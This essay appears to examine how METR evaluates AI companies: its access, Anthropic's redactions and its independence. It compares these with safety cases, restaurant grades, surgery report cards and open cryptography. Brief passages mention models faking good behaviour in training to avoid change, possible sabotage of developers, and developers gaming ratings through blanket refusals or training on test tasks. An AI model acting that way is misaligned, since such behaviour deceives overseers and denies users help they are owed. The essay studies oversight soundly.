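Cotra, who worked on the report, has described how the companies answered METR's written questions. METR's contacts, whom she praises, passed the answers up the chain, lawyers and communications staff reviewed them, and METR received a "Very Official Response". An engineer might mention over lunch that a training run had gone strangely, but that remark probably wouldn't appear in an answer reviewed this way.

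Secrecy also limited who could think about the answers. The small group at METR that had seen everything couldn't discuss it with more people until months later, when METR had settled the redactions. Those people then raised considerations that the group had missed. The METR employee who spent three weeks inside Anthropic in March worked under even tighter secrecy, and had to keep how the work was going from his own manager.

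METR acknowledged that it had not designed the pilot to hold companies robustly to account, and listed several weaknesses:

- Any company could withdraw silently before approving the release of its confidential information.
- Companies could redact or anonymise that information, and METR mentioned a redaction only if it judged it highly relevant to its conclusions about risk.
- METR sometimes left out an unflattering claim if it was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main assessment.
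- METR tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies.

The option to leave silently seems the worst of these. A company that disliked its private report could have left, and readers would never have known it had taken part. The four named companies all stayed, but METR had a reason to keep them happy while they could still leave. Leaving out weak claims is reasonable if METR was equally strict about flattering ones. Avoiding comparisons probably made companies easier to recruit, but it also spared the worst performer embarrassment.

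The companies had no right to approve the public report, which was an improvement on the terms of earlier work. METR sent them a draft a week before publication and made minor edits in response to their comments.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's second big investigation examined only how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff equal to about two and a half full-time people worked on it from 12 August to 29 October 2026, or a little over half a year of work for one person. They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on test results, training compute, headcount and the use of AI.

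Anthropic also shared its analyses of the speed-up and forecasts for a future model, according to a METR list that Mowshowitz quotes. The company could turn down individual requests, but Brinsa writes that the access exceeded METR's expectations. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

To measure progress, METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast scores rose after October 2025 with how fast they rose between March 2024 and October 2025.

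Outsiders normally know only when a company releases a model. METR also knew when each model became available to most Anthropic employees, so it could include models that the public had never used. Mowshowitz points out that the public models alone might have shown a single jump when Mythos appeared and otherwise the same rate of progress as before. The data on internal models made a lasting change in the trend more plausible.

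METR's best guess was that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but the estimates varied widely:

| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with March 2024 to October 2025 |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it |
| Main benchmark analysis | 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
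| Analysis including other developers' models | 1.4 times |

The confidence interval covers uncertainty in each model's score but not the choice of which models to include. METR thought most of the alternative analyses fitted the data about equally well. It suggested that the lower figure of 1.4 might arise because Anthropic's earlier models were scored too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. Anthropic may also have had an unusually slow period before late 2025, which would exaggerate the later increase. All of these figures are for tasks with clear answers, and the METR team was not unanimous.

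METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the speed-up by October 2026. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but much less sure how much of the speed-up came from AI rather than other factors. On a simple reading, if progress is twice as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, progress without AI would be 1.2 times as fast as before. If AI's share were 40%, it would be 1.6 times as fast. Anthropic's staff disagreed about the share, and one thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

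In informal polls on Slack, Anthropic's staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster on average. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Cotra argues that it fits the main estimate surprisingly well, because researchers' labour is only one input to progress. If labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, output grows with the square root of each, so doubling output with the same computing power takes four times as much labour. Cotra's fuller calculation, which allows for uncertainty about the speed-up and for new ideas becoming harder to find, suggests a figure of about ten. This calculation is very rough and shows only that the two numbers are compatible.

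METR's staff seem to have learned a lot from their access. Mowshowitz says the team had not expected much acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt, a member of METR's technical staff, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. The staff already followed the subject closely, so if access changed their minds, it probably gave them new information.

Mowshowitz was not surprised, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying similar things in public. If he is right, much of METR's contribution was to make a company's claim believable. That is useful, but only if people trust METR.

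### What Anthropic removed

Readers have to trust METR's assessment a great deal. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions, but it wrote that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers.

METR had the right to say whether its findings depended on redacted information, and it published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. The hidden material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks that might slow research. Cotra, who works at METR but did not see the unredacted report, notes that the reasons for crediting AI with most of the speed-up are also hidden.

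Readers can therefore examine the benchmark estimate of 1.9 and argue about the method, but they can't do the same for the 80%. A small group understands the evidence, and everyone else has to decide whether to believe them. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

The Frontier Risk Report was better in this respect, despite its weaker terms. METR stated that, except where noted, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. Anthropic hadn't necessarily become more secretive by November. To assess the speed of Anthropic's research well, METR needed evidence that the company would never want to publish, because research speed is closely tied to trade secrets.

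Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its Responsible Scaling Policy, defended the redactions in a post that Brinsa quotes from an Associated Press report. He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other labs how to speed up. Even people who don't care about Anthropic's profits should take this argument seriously, since helping other labs do AI research faster could make the race between companies more dangerous. But a company that only wanted to protect its lead would make the same argument, and outsiders can't read the redacted passages to see which reason applies.

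Midway through the investigation, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR had not yet reached a conclusion, so Anthropic was not suppressing a finding, but outsiders can't compare how much computing power it devotes to safety with what it says about safety. METR could at least tell the public that the check had been planned.

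Many people accepted METR's conclusion anyway. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, and Mowshowitz writes that the assessment led many people to expect advanced AI sooner. He would have liked fewer redactions but accepted them as a condition of getting a report at all. He also wants Congress to subpoena Anthropic and read the full version.

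Six weeks before the assessment came out, Cotra (2026) had argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* for a much higher standard. Scientists outside a company should be able to see enough evidence to form their own views on difficult questions, though they would still have to trust that evaluators were not lying. Other companies could then copy safety practices that worked. People could also judge the evaluators, which would make it harder for a company to get away with choosing a friendly one.

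Cotra thinks METR came fairly close to this in its August 2026 investigation of an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face. METR published an appendix on its methods but did not release its prompts or code. Cotra writes that a careful reader's interpretation of the report is "about as good as mine". She could not say that about the November assessment, because even she had not seen most of the key evidence.

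A second evaluator could partly make up for the missing evidence. It would receive the same confidential data as METR and write down its own estimate before seeing METR's. Close agreement would give the public some reason to trust the result without revealing secrets, though it would be weaker evidence if both teams came from the same small research community.

### Anthropic's case for letting evaluators in

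In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on every frontier company to give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, and committed Anthropic to doing so. On 15 October, the company announced its first team of such evaluators in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). By then it had also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies promised to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators.

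Anthropic says it wants to be publicly accountable for its decisions but cannot publish everything relevant to them, because some of the information would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. It therefore gives the information to evaluators, who share evidence and reasoned conclusions with the public. Anthropic aims for the evaluators to understand its systems about as well as it does.

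Anthropic says evaluators need expertise, including knowledge of how tests can mislead. For example, a model may behave well during training only to avoid being changed. Evaluators also need independence, so they should not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially.

Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment and a place to work. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that they can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's risk assessment team. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about risk, but *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) notes that the company can require METR to redact some sensitive findings.

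These terms are better than those of an ordinary pre-release test. For one such test, METR (2026) had API access to Claude Mythos 5.2, some information from the company and an interview with a researcher. Anthropic could edit METR's summary before both sides agreed on the final text. METR referred readers to the November assessment for a fuller picture, because it had seen much more internal information there.

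| Work by METR in 2026 | What METR could use | The company's power over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report | Best internal models, raw reasoning, written answers | Could redact or withdraw silently; could not veto the report |
| Test of Claude Mythos 5.2 | The model, some internal information, one interview | Could review and edit |
| Acceleration assessment | Internal data and about 15 interviews | Could redact; METR could say where it mattered |
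| Six-person team at Anthropic | Internal tools and systems, much as staff use them | Could require some redactions; no veto |

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that the acceleration assessment was almost finished when Anthropic announced the new team, and that METR did not have unrestricted access to internal systems for it. The assessment is therefore only a partial test of the new arrangement. A better test would be whether the six employees can publish something that embarrasses Anthropic, with enough evidence for outsiders to check it.

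Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. It has held early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Repeatable tests would help most with trust, because other people could run them without seeing any of Anthropic's secrets.

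### Other companies

Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their internal models for the Frontier Risk Report, and METR says it has also piloted risk assessments with Amazon. Short exercises inside Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses in their safeguards. OpenAI says it has since fixed the ones that affected its live systems, though Bot Mutiny notes that METR has not verified this.

Those fixes are the clearest sign that outsiders working inside a company can change its systems as well as its documents. A permanent team would be well placed to verify such fixes, because assessors who leave after three weeks have to rely on the company's account of what happened next.

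The companies may also become easier to compare if METR repeats the Frontier Risk Report, which it tentatively planned to do in late 2026. If a company took part in the first report but not the second, people would notice and ask why.

### Is METR independent enough?

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside some banks. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) attacked the comparison in mid-September, before Anthropic had announced its terms. Gyges argues that METR is not a meaningful check because it is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff and has no authority that Anthropic can't take away.

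METR had disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies", and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges notes that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally be considered to have a conflict of interest, and suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to publicly review any such conflicts.

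METR says accurate and impartial assessments are its highest priority. Its policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where possible and disclose the rest in its reports. In the November assessment, it disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed the person's work. Disclosure lets readers allow for a conflict but doesn't remove it. Anthropic will probably want to hire other good evaluators too, so a waiting period like the one for senior bank examiners would do more than disclosure.

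METR takes no funding from AI companies, but it does accept large numbers of free tokens, the units of text by which companies charge for their models. Gyges points out that the tokens are worth millions of dollars, but is confident that METR would never sell them. Free tokens seem harmless when they are used for testing a model, since an evaluator can't test a model without using it. But METR also uses them for its general research and engineering, which saves it money that it would otherwise have to raise.

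Gyges also traces a less direct link through Coefficient Giving, a major funder of nonprofit work on AI. Its main donors have invested in Anthropic, and its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, works there and is married to the company's president. Under its old name, Coefficient Giving funded the organisation that METR split off from. More recently, METR received $10 million from a RAND Corporation programme that Coefficient Giving had financed. Gyges suspects that the money was always meant for METR but admits having no proof.

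METR has many other donors, including large foundations and the UK's AISI, and it can't accept donations made by or at the direction of employees of frontier AI companies. That rule doesn't cover investors, who are Gyges's concern. Still, an indirect grant from a foundation seems a weaker influence than being paid directly by the audited company, as auditors were under Gujarat's old system. Anthropic's control over access is probably the bigger problem.

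The objection about staff is partly right. METR has told the press that it has about 35 employees, and Anthropic has thousands. Six people can't watch everything that happens there, but they may not need to, because a small team can discourage misconduct across a large company if it can look at any record without warning. That works only if the company can't refuse, and Anthropic could decline individual requests during the acceleration assessment.

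The assessors' lack of authority is probably the most important objection, though Gyges lists it last and calls it perhaps the least important. A bank supervisor has legal authority. METR's employees can write that Anthropic has plausibly crossed one of its own thresholds, as they did in November, but they can't make the company delay a model, and it can ask them to leave. Better disclosure about friendships and donors would not change that.

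METR has some leverage. Anthropic announced the arrangement publicly, so ending it after a critical report would look terrible. METR has also shown that it is willing to annoy Anthropic, by publishing its disagreement about the threshold and telling readers how much evidence Anthropic had removed. But in the same assessment, METR noted that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. Gyges had made a similar point two months earlier.

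## The record of safety cases, public ratings and open designs in other fields

AI companies began letting assessors work inside them only in March 2026, and nobody can count the catastrophes these assessors have prevented. Other fields have decades of experience with safety cases, public ratings and published designs, and in some of them researchers can count outcomes such as deaths or cases of food poisoning.

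### Safety cases after Piper Alpha

On the evening of 6 July 1988, workers on Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the North Sea, needed to start a spare pump. The day shift had taken a safety valve off the pump's pipework for maintenance and not put it back. The public inquiry, led by the judge Lord Cullen, concluded that the night shift probably didn't know this, because the paperwork for the valve was separate from the paperwork for the pump. When they started the pump, gas condensate leaked and exploded. The disaster killed 167 people.

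Cullen's 1990 report recommended that offshore operators write safety cases, as Britain's nuclear industry had done since 1965. Regulators had mostly told companies which equipment and procedures to use. The new approach, which became law in 1992, required the company to identify the hazards of each installation and argue that it had dealt with them. After a transition period, a company could not legally run a platform unless the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the regulator, had accepted its case.

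No British platform has had a disaster on that scale since, but this is weak evidence that safety cases work. Suppose that without them, a disaster like Piper Alpha would happen about once every 30 years. Then even if safety cases did nothing, the chance of having no such disaster in the 33 years from 1993 to 2026 would be (29/30)³³, or about 33%.

Smaller accidents are common enough to count, but there is no good earlier figure to compare them with. HSE set up its database of oil and gas leaks in 1992 because Cullen had recommended better reporting. The figures also vary a lot from year to year. HSE counted 61 serious leaks in 2008–09, a record low at the time, and 85 the next year.

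The effect of safety cases is also hard to isolate because so much else changed at the same time. HSE took over from a government department that had also been responsible for promoting oil production. Operators installed emergency shutoff valves on pipelines and gave workers better-protected shelters. Writing safety cases may have prompted some of these improvements, but the industry would have made some of them anyway because a platform had just burned down.

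The nuclear record is even less informative. Britain has never had a nuclear power station accident like those at Three Mile Island or Chernobyl, but neither have most countries that regulate nuclear power differently.

AI companies have adopted safety cases, but they mostly decide for themselves whether those cases are good enough. Offshore, HSE could refuse to accept a case, and the platform then had to stay shut. Offshore engineers in 1993 also understood how gas leaks and burns far better than AI researchers understand how a model might come to sabotage its developer.

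### The Nimrod

On 2 September 2006, a Nimrod, a British military reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had probably escaped and touched a very hot pipe. The aircraft's fairly new safety case covered the risk of fire in that part of the plane and rated it improbable.

The British government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, to find out what had gone wrong. His 2009 review found that BAE Systems, the company that prepared most of the safety case, had left over 40% of the hazards "open" and over 30% "unclassified", but had given the Ministry of Defence the impression that the work was complete. QinetiQ, the ministry's independent adviser, endorsed the work without checking it properly, and the ministry's own team then accepted it. All three assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had been flying for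 more than 30 years, so they treated the safety case as a formality.

MIT's *Risk Management in the Oil and Gas Industry* uses the Nimrod accident as an example of a "Paperwork Culture", in which employees write elaborate arguments that a system is safe but spend little time making it safe. The dangerous design was decades old and did not come from the safety case, so the paper slightly overstates the point when it calls the safety case a major contributor to the accident. Haddon-Cave complained that the safety case had been the best chance to find the flaw, and that everyone involved had wasted it.

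He wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter and easier to understand, and to rename them "risk cases" so that their writers would not start by assuming safety. Feakins and colleagues note that the ministry rejected risk cases. They also cite the safety researcher Tim Kelly, who complained in 2008 about safety cases that become "shelf-ware", documents that a company finishes and then ignores.

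The Nimrod example applies uncomfortably well to AI. When METR agreed in March 2026 that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, it relied partly on weeks of uneventful public use, but the Nimrod had flown uneventfully for three decades before the accident. QinetiQ's failure also shows that independence and access are not enough if the reviewer doesn't do the work. But noticing that 40% of the hazards were still open took no expertise. If the ministry had had to publish the hazard list, or even show it to a few sceptical engineers, somebody would probably have asked about the open ones.

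### Leveson's critique

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that people who have to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, a tendency psychologists call confirmation bias. She thinks this problem is more basic than a few badly written safety cases. She would rather have engineers assume the system is unsafe and search for ways it could cause harm.

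After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, her paper became part of an American debate about whether to adopt safety cases. It attracted particular attention for stating that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, had "much higher accident rates". Peter Wilkinson called this a "bold statement" in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*.

Comparing offshore drilling with a different industry provides little evidence against safety cases, because drilling at sea is dangerous for reasons that have nothing to do with paperwork. Industries may also adopt safety cases because they have had terrible accidents, as Britain's offshore industry did. A fair test would compare similar platforms with and without safety cases.

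Leveson prefers programmes like SUBSAFE, which the US Navy started after the submarine *Thresher* sank in 1963. SUBSAFE sets strict requirements for the parts that keep water out and let the submarine surface, and demands physical evidence that each part meets them. The Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat in the half-century before SUBSAFE and has lost only one since, the *Scorpion*, which it had not yet certified. This record is more impressive than the offshore one, but it has the same weakness, since submarine design and training also improved over those decades. SUBSAFE is also hard to copy for AI, because engineers know what pressure a hull must withstand, but nobody knows the equivalent for a language model.

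Habli, Alexander and Hawkins defend safety cases and concede part of the criticism. They reject as false the complaint that engineers write safety cases only at the end of development. But they find the worry about confirmation bias credible, and they admit there is little empirical evidence of what safety cases achieve. They add that people could question every other safety activity on the same grounds. That's a reasonable reply to someone who singles out safety cases, though it doesn't help anyone decide how to spend a safety budget.

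NASA funded some of the most direct attempts to find out whether assurance cases, a broader term that includes safety cases, do what their supporters claim. Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill (2015) described twelve uses of assurance cases in different fields and reviewed the methods for evaluating them. For a follow-up, *Understanding what it means for assurance cases to "work"* (2017), they surveyed more than 50 sources, interviewed about a dozen practitioners and collected the evidence for and against seven claimed benefits. This work helps show what practitioners believe, but neither project compared accident rates in systems with and without assurance cases.

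Methods for quantifying how much confidence a safety case deserves have an even weaker record. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* reports that their inventors rarely test them with experiments or historical data. They usually work through one example and note that the answer looks plausible.

After about sixty years of use, nobody has shown whether safety cases reduce accidents. AI developers who justify safety cases by their long use elsewhere are relying on other industries' judgement rather than measured results. Leveson's advice is easier to act on, because a developer can ask a separate team to argue that the system is unsafe, as the reviewers of DeepMind's case did when they used Assurance 2.0.

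### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

In January 1998, Los Angeles County began giving restaurants hygiene grades to display in their windows. Inspectors scored each restaurant out of 100, and a score of 90 or more earned an A. The economists Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie found in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003) that scores rose and that customers began to pay attention to hygiene when choosing where to eat.

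Higher scores could mean that inspectors had become more generous, so Jin and Leslie also looked at hospital admissions for food poisoning and similar illnesses. They compared Los Angeles with the rest of California before and after the grades appeared, and estimated that the grades reduced these admissions by about 20%. They also found evidence that restaurants had become cleaner, not only that customers had moved to the clean ones. For years this was one of the best-known examples of disclosure making people safer.

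In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019), Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader checked the result using more years of hospital data and records of illnesses that doctors must report, and the 20% effect disappeared. They found that the largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had hit the south of the state before the grades began. When the outbreak ended, illness fell in Los Angeles, but it also fell in other southern counties that had not changed how they graded restaurants.

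Suppose a county normally has 100 hospital admissions a year and an outbreak raises that to 125. If the county introduces restaurant grades then and the outbreak ends, admissions fall by 20% even if no restaurant has changed anything. People could easily credit the grades with the drop.

The reanalysis removes the best evidence that grades work, though normal variation in foodborne illness could hide a small benefit. Ho had also found problems with the grades themselves in an earlier study, *Fudging the Nudge* (2012). Nearly every restaurant in San Diego had an A, and in New York a restaurant's score at one inspection did little to predict its score at the next.

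The effect of public ratings should be easy to measure for restaurants, because there are thousands of them, inspectors visit regularly, and hospitals record who gets sick. If researchers could misread the evidence of success there for 16 years, nobody should be confident about whether the Foundation Model Transparency Index makes AI safer. The index covers only 13 companies, so one company's bad year could look like a trend. Anyone who studies AI disclosure should at least copy Ho and colleagues' check by testing whether companies that disclosed nothing new improved by the same amount.

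### Heart surgeons' report cards

At the end of 1990, New York State began publishing death rates for coronary bypass surgery, an operation that routes blood around blocked arteries. Pennsylvania followed two years later. Some surgeons treat sicker patients than others, so both states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were.

Edward Hannan and colleagues (1994) reported that New York's adjusted death rate for bypass surgery fell from 4.17% in 1989 to 2.45% in 1992, a drop of 41%. Part of this drop may have come from hospitals acting on the figures. Mark Chassin and colleagues (1996) reported that 27 surgeons who did few bypass operations stopped doing them in those years, and that their patients' adjusted death rate had been 11.9%.

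But a surgeon can also improve a published death rate by refusing dangerous cases. In an invented example, a surgeon has 90 ordinary patients with a 2% risk of dying and ten very sick ones with a 15% risk. On average, 3.3 of the 100 will die. If the surgeon refuses the ten, the published rate falls to 2%. But if those ten have a 30% risk of dying without surgery, average deaths among all 100 rise to 4.8.

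Adjusting for illness is supposed to remove this incentive, but the formula can use only what hospitals record. A surgeon who meets the patient may notice frailty that isn't in the data. If the formula gives the ten sick patients a 10% risk and the surgeon can tell it is really 15%, operating on them will still hurt the surgeon's score.

David Dranove, Daniel Kessler, Mark McClellan and Mark Satterthwaite (2003) designed their study, *Is More Information Better?*, to detect this. They used records from 1987 to 1994 of elderly patients on Medicare, the American public insurance programme. They followed everyone who went to hospital with a heart attack, not only those who had surgery, because surgeons can't choose who has a heart attack. They compared changes in New York and Pennsylvania with changes in other states.

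After the report cards came out, surgeons in the two states operated on healthier patients. One clear benefit was that very sick patients became more likely to go to hospitals suited to treating them. But overall, patients cost more to treat and had worse health outcomes, and the sickest did worst. Dranove and colleagues concluded that the report cards had done more harm than good, at least in the short run.

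Doctors' own reports fit this. In a survey of Pennsylvania doctors by Eric Schneider and Arnold Epstein (1996), 63% of heart surgeons said they had become less willing to operate on the sickest patients, and 59% of cardiologists said it had become harder to find surgeons for them.

The harm is still in dispute. Eric Peterson and colleagues (1998) found that deaths within 30 days of bypass surgery fell by 33% among New York's Medicare patients between 1987 and 1992, compared with 19% nationally. They also found no sign that elderly New Yorkers had lost access to the operation. Their study and Dranove and colleagues' used different comparisons and somewhat different years, and New York may have done better than Pennsylvania. Dranove and colleagues' design is better at detecting harm to people who never had the surgery.

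AI developers can make a model refuse difficult requests, much as doctors can turn away patients. If a public rating counted only harmful answers, a developer could improve its rating by having the model decline most medical questions, including ones from people who badly need help. The rating would have to count unhelpful refusals too. Unlike New York's officials, AI raters can give every model the same tasks, so a developer can't pick easier ones, although it may be able to train its model on the test tasks.

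### Kerckhoffs's principle

Openness is much more routine in cryptography than in medicine or oil. In 1883, the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy captured the whole system, as long as the key stayed secret. An army can replace a stolen key in minutes, but replacing every unit's cipher machine might take years.

Modern cryptographers hold that designers should publish their methods and invite people to break them. In 1997, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) opened a public competition for a new standard cipher. It accepted 15 designs, and the rival teams spent about two years attacking one another's. The winner became the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) in 2001, and nobody has found a practical attack on the full version.

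Secret designs have often turned out to be insecure. The Dutch company NXP kept the cipher in its MIFARE Classic smart cards secret, but in 2007 and 2008 researchers worked it out by examining the chips and then broke it. About a billion of the cards existed by then, many used as transport passes and building keys.

Openness lets people look for flaws but doesn't guarantee that they will find them. SIKE, a candidate in a later NIST competition, had been public for years before researchers broke it completely in 2022. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) notes that the attack took an hour on a laptop.

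### HAWK

HAWK was a digital signature scheme, a way to prove that a message or a piece of software comes from the person who claims to have sent it. It was meant to resist quantum computers, which could break most of the signatures in use today. Its designers published it in 2022 and entered it in a NIST competition. The competition had 40 candidates in the first round in June 2023 and 14 in the second round in October 2024 (NIST, 2025). On 14 May 2026, HAWK was still among the nine left for the third round (NIST, *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures*, 2026).

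NIST had asked people to attack the candidates. Liu (2025), in *reminder about "Additional Digital Signatures for Post-Quantum Cryptography," round 2*, repeated the invitation on NIST's public mailing list in December 2025. In its status report, NIST specifically encouraged more analysis of the mathematical problem behind HAWK, according to Saarinen (2026), in *On AI & Cryptanalysis*.

Claude Mythos Preview and one Anthropic researcher, who knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this kind of cryptography, developed the successful attack on HAWK. The scheme hides its secret key in a lattice, a regular grid of points in hundreds of dimensions. Earlier work had shown that anyone who could find a certain kind of symmetry in the lattice could attack the scheme, but nobody knew whether finding one was feasible. Several copies of the model worked on the problem together. One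 dropped the crucial idea too soon, but another made it work. The work took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000.

Qtonic Quantum (2026), a security company that summarised the mailing-list discussion, gives the figures for the two larger versions of HAWK:

| Version | Estimated work to break it, before | After the attack | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256 | 2⁶⁴ steps | 2³⁸ steps | About 67 million times |
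| HAWK-512 | 2¹⁵⁰ steps | 2¹⁰⁸ steps | About 4 trillion times |
| HAWK-1024 | 2²⁸⁸ steps | 2¹⁸² steps | About 10³² times |

Only HAWK-256 became breakable in practice, and its designers had published it as a target for attackers, not for real use. The researchers recovered one of its keys in a few hours on a single server. The other two versions were still far too hard for anyone to break. Their designers could have restored the lost security by roughly doubling the size of the keys, but that would have undercut HAWK's main attraction, which was that it was small and fast.

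Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June and published it on 28 July. The designers withdrew HAWK the next day, and NIST's *Round 3 Additional Signatures* records the withdrawal. No product had to change, because nobody was using HAWK yet.

Anthropic says HAWK survived two years of expert review, though by NIST's dates it was closer to three. The experts also had most of what they needed to find the attack. Saarinen writes that most of its ingredients were well known to HAWK's designers. The cryptography blog post *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) says the attack needed no fundamentally new mathematics, only a more thorough use of existing tools. There are many candidate schemes and few people able to attack them, so it isn't surprising that nobody had been thorough enough.

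Someone would probably have found the weakness soon anyway. A draft dated 17 July describes a weaker attack that a different researcher had found by another route, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6. The cryptographer Cong Ling wrote on the mailing list that a method his group had presented earlier in 2026 potentially implied a similar attack.

His group had also published its own attack in June, which turned out not to work. It would have been much worse for HAWK, but it depended on four unproven assumptions. Saarinen spent two days testing it with AI models. In a tiny version of the problem, one of the key steps succeeded in 17 of 2,467 attempts. When he doubled the size, it failed in all 51 attempts, and he traced the failure to one of the four assumptions. Saarinen could check the critics' work as well as the design because both HAWK and the attack were public.

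HAWK is the best example here of outside understanding removing a flaw before it could hurt anyone, but some of what made it work would be hard to reproduce in AI safety. Other cryptographers could easily check whether the attack recovered the key, and one of them confirmed it within about five hours. Claims without a working demonstration take much longer to check. Mythos also found a faster attack on a weakened version of AES, but it takes far too many steps for anyone to run, and two Anthropic researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that it was right. A claim that a model might secretly sabotage its developer usually lacks a working demonstration too, and unlike the AES result, it has no theorem behind it.

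The episode does make publishing a safety argument look more valuable than it used to. Publishing a document may achieve little if few experts have time to read it. But an AI model can spend 60 hours on one document and will try ideas that a busy expert would skip. It can do this only if the developer has published enough detail to attack, as HAWK's designers had.

Sometimes the right response to a new weakness is to keep to the existing plan. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic released a quantum attack on some of the mathematics behind ML-KEM, a standard for setting up encryption keys, and ML-DSA, a standard for digital signatures. Organisations are already adopting both. The Hacker News' *Claude AI Finds Quantum Attack on ML-KEM and ML-DSA Math* (2026) reports that a group of 21 outside cryptographers found that the attack posed no practical threat and advised everyone to keep switching to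 the new standards. At the key sizes people use, it would need far more computing resources than existing attacks. The outsiders learned something important about the long-term future of these systems, but a rushed change would probably have made people less safe, since the older systems are easier for a quantum computer to break.

### The unexplained seeds

Another American standard, a set of elliptic curves that NIST published in 2000, has almost the opposite history to HAWK's. Many computers use these mathematical objects to sign messages and set up secure connections. Valsorda (2026) explains in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* that each curve came from a starting number called a seed. The National Security Agency (NSA) had supplied the seeds without explanation, so outsiders could check that a seed produced its curve but not where the seed had come from.

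An agency that knew of a secret weakness in some curves could have kept trying seeds until one produced a weak curve. This worry had some basis. Cook (2026) points out in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves* that the NSA did put a backdoor in a different standard, a random number generator called Dual_EC_DRBG. The curves mattered because, as Valsorda notes, they help to secure much of the web.

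The best available explanation for the seeds was that an NSA employee, Jerry Solinas, had made them from a joke phrase, something like "Give Bob and Jerry a raise", according to a recollection quoted in Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026). Solinas had forgotten the exact words, and he died in 2023. Valsorda offered a bounty to anyone who could find the phrase.

In October 2026, Anthropic's researchers and Claude found that the seeds came from an ordinary random number generator, not from a phrase. Somebody had started the generator with the time on a computer's clock, in 1997 and 1998. Valsorda wrote his own program to check this and got the same seeds.

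The answer makes a backdoor very unlikely. Two years contain about 63 million seconds, so even if the NSA could have picked any of them and then any of the first 16 suitable curves, it would have had only about a billion (2³⁰) options. One proposed method for planting a weak curve needed 2⁷⁰ options, about a trillion times as many. A minor open question is why NIST published only about half of the valid seeds the generator produces.

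So the curves were probably fine. Secrecy did not make them less secure, but Valsorda writes that years of speculation damaged confidence in a sound system. The NSA could have prevented most of this by writing one line about the clock in the standard in 1997. Openness about a design is a poor guide to its quality. HAWK had a serious weakness even though its designers explained everything. The NSA explained almost nothing about the seeds but, as far as anyone can tell, did nothing wrong.

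AI developers make many choices like the choice of seed. For example, a developer might set a threshold for dangerous capabilities at 50% because of careful analysis or because someone preferred a round number. If the developer records the reason when it makes the choice, outsiders can check it later. Most such choices don't leave behind a number that an AI model can trace to a clock, so an unrecorded reason may be impossible to recover once the staff have forgotten it.

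### When openness helped

Openness worked best where people could tell whether a flaw was real, reviewers gained something by finding it, and someone could stop the system from being used.

| Case | Could people measure the outcome? | Did reviewers gain by finding faults? | Could somebody stop use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offshore safety cases | Leaks, but not disasters | It was the inspectors' job | HSE could refuse the case |
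| Nimrod | Not before the crash | Apparently not | The ministry could ground the aircraft |
| Restaurant grades | Yes, but outbreaks confused the figures | Little | The county could close a restaurant |
| Surgery report cards | Yes, but surgeons could choose patients | Little | Hospitals could stop a surgeon operating |
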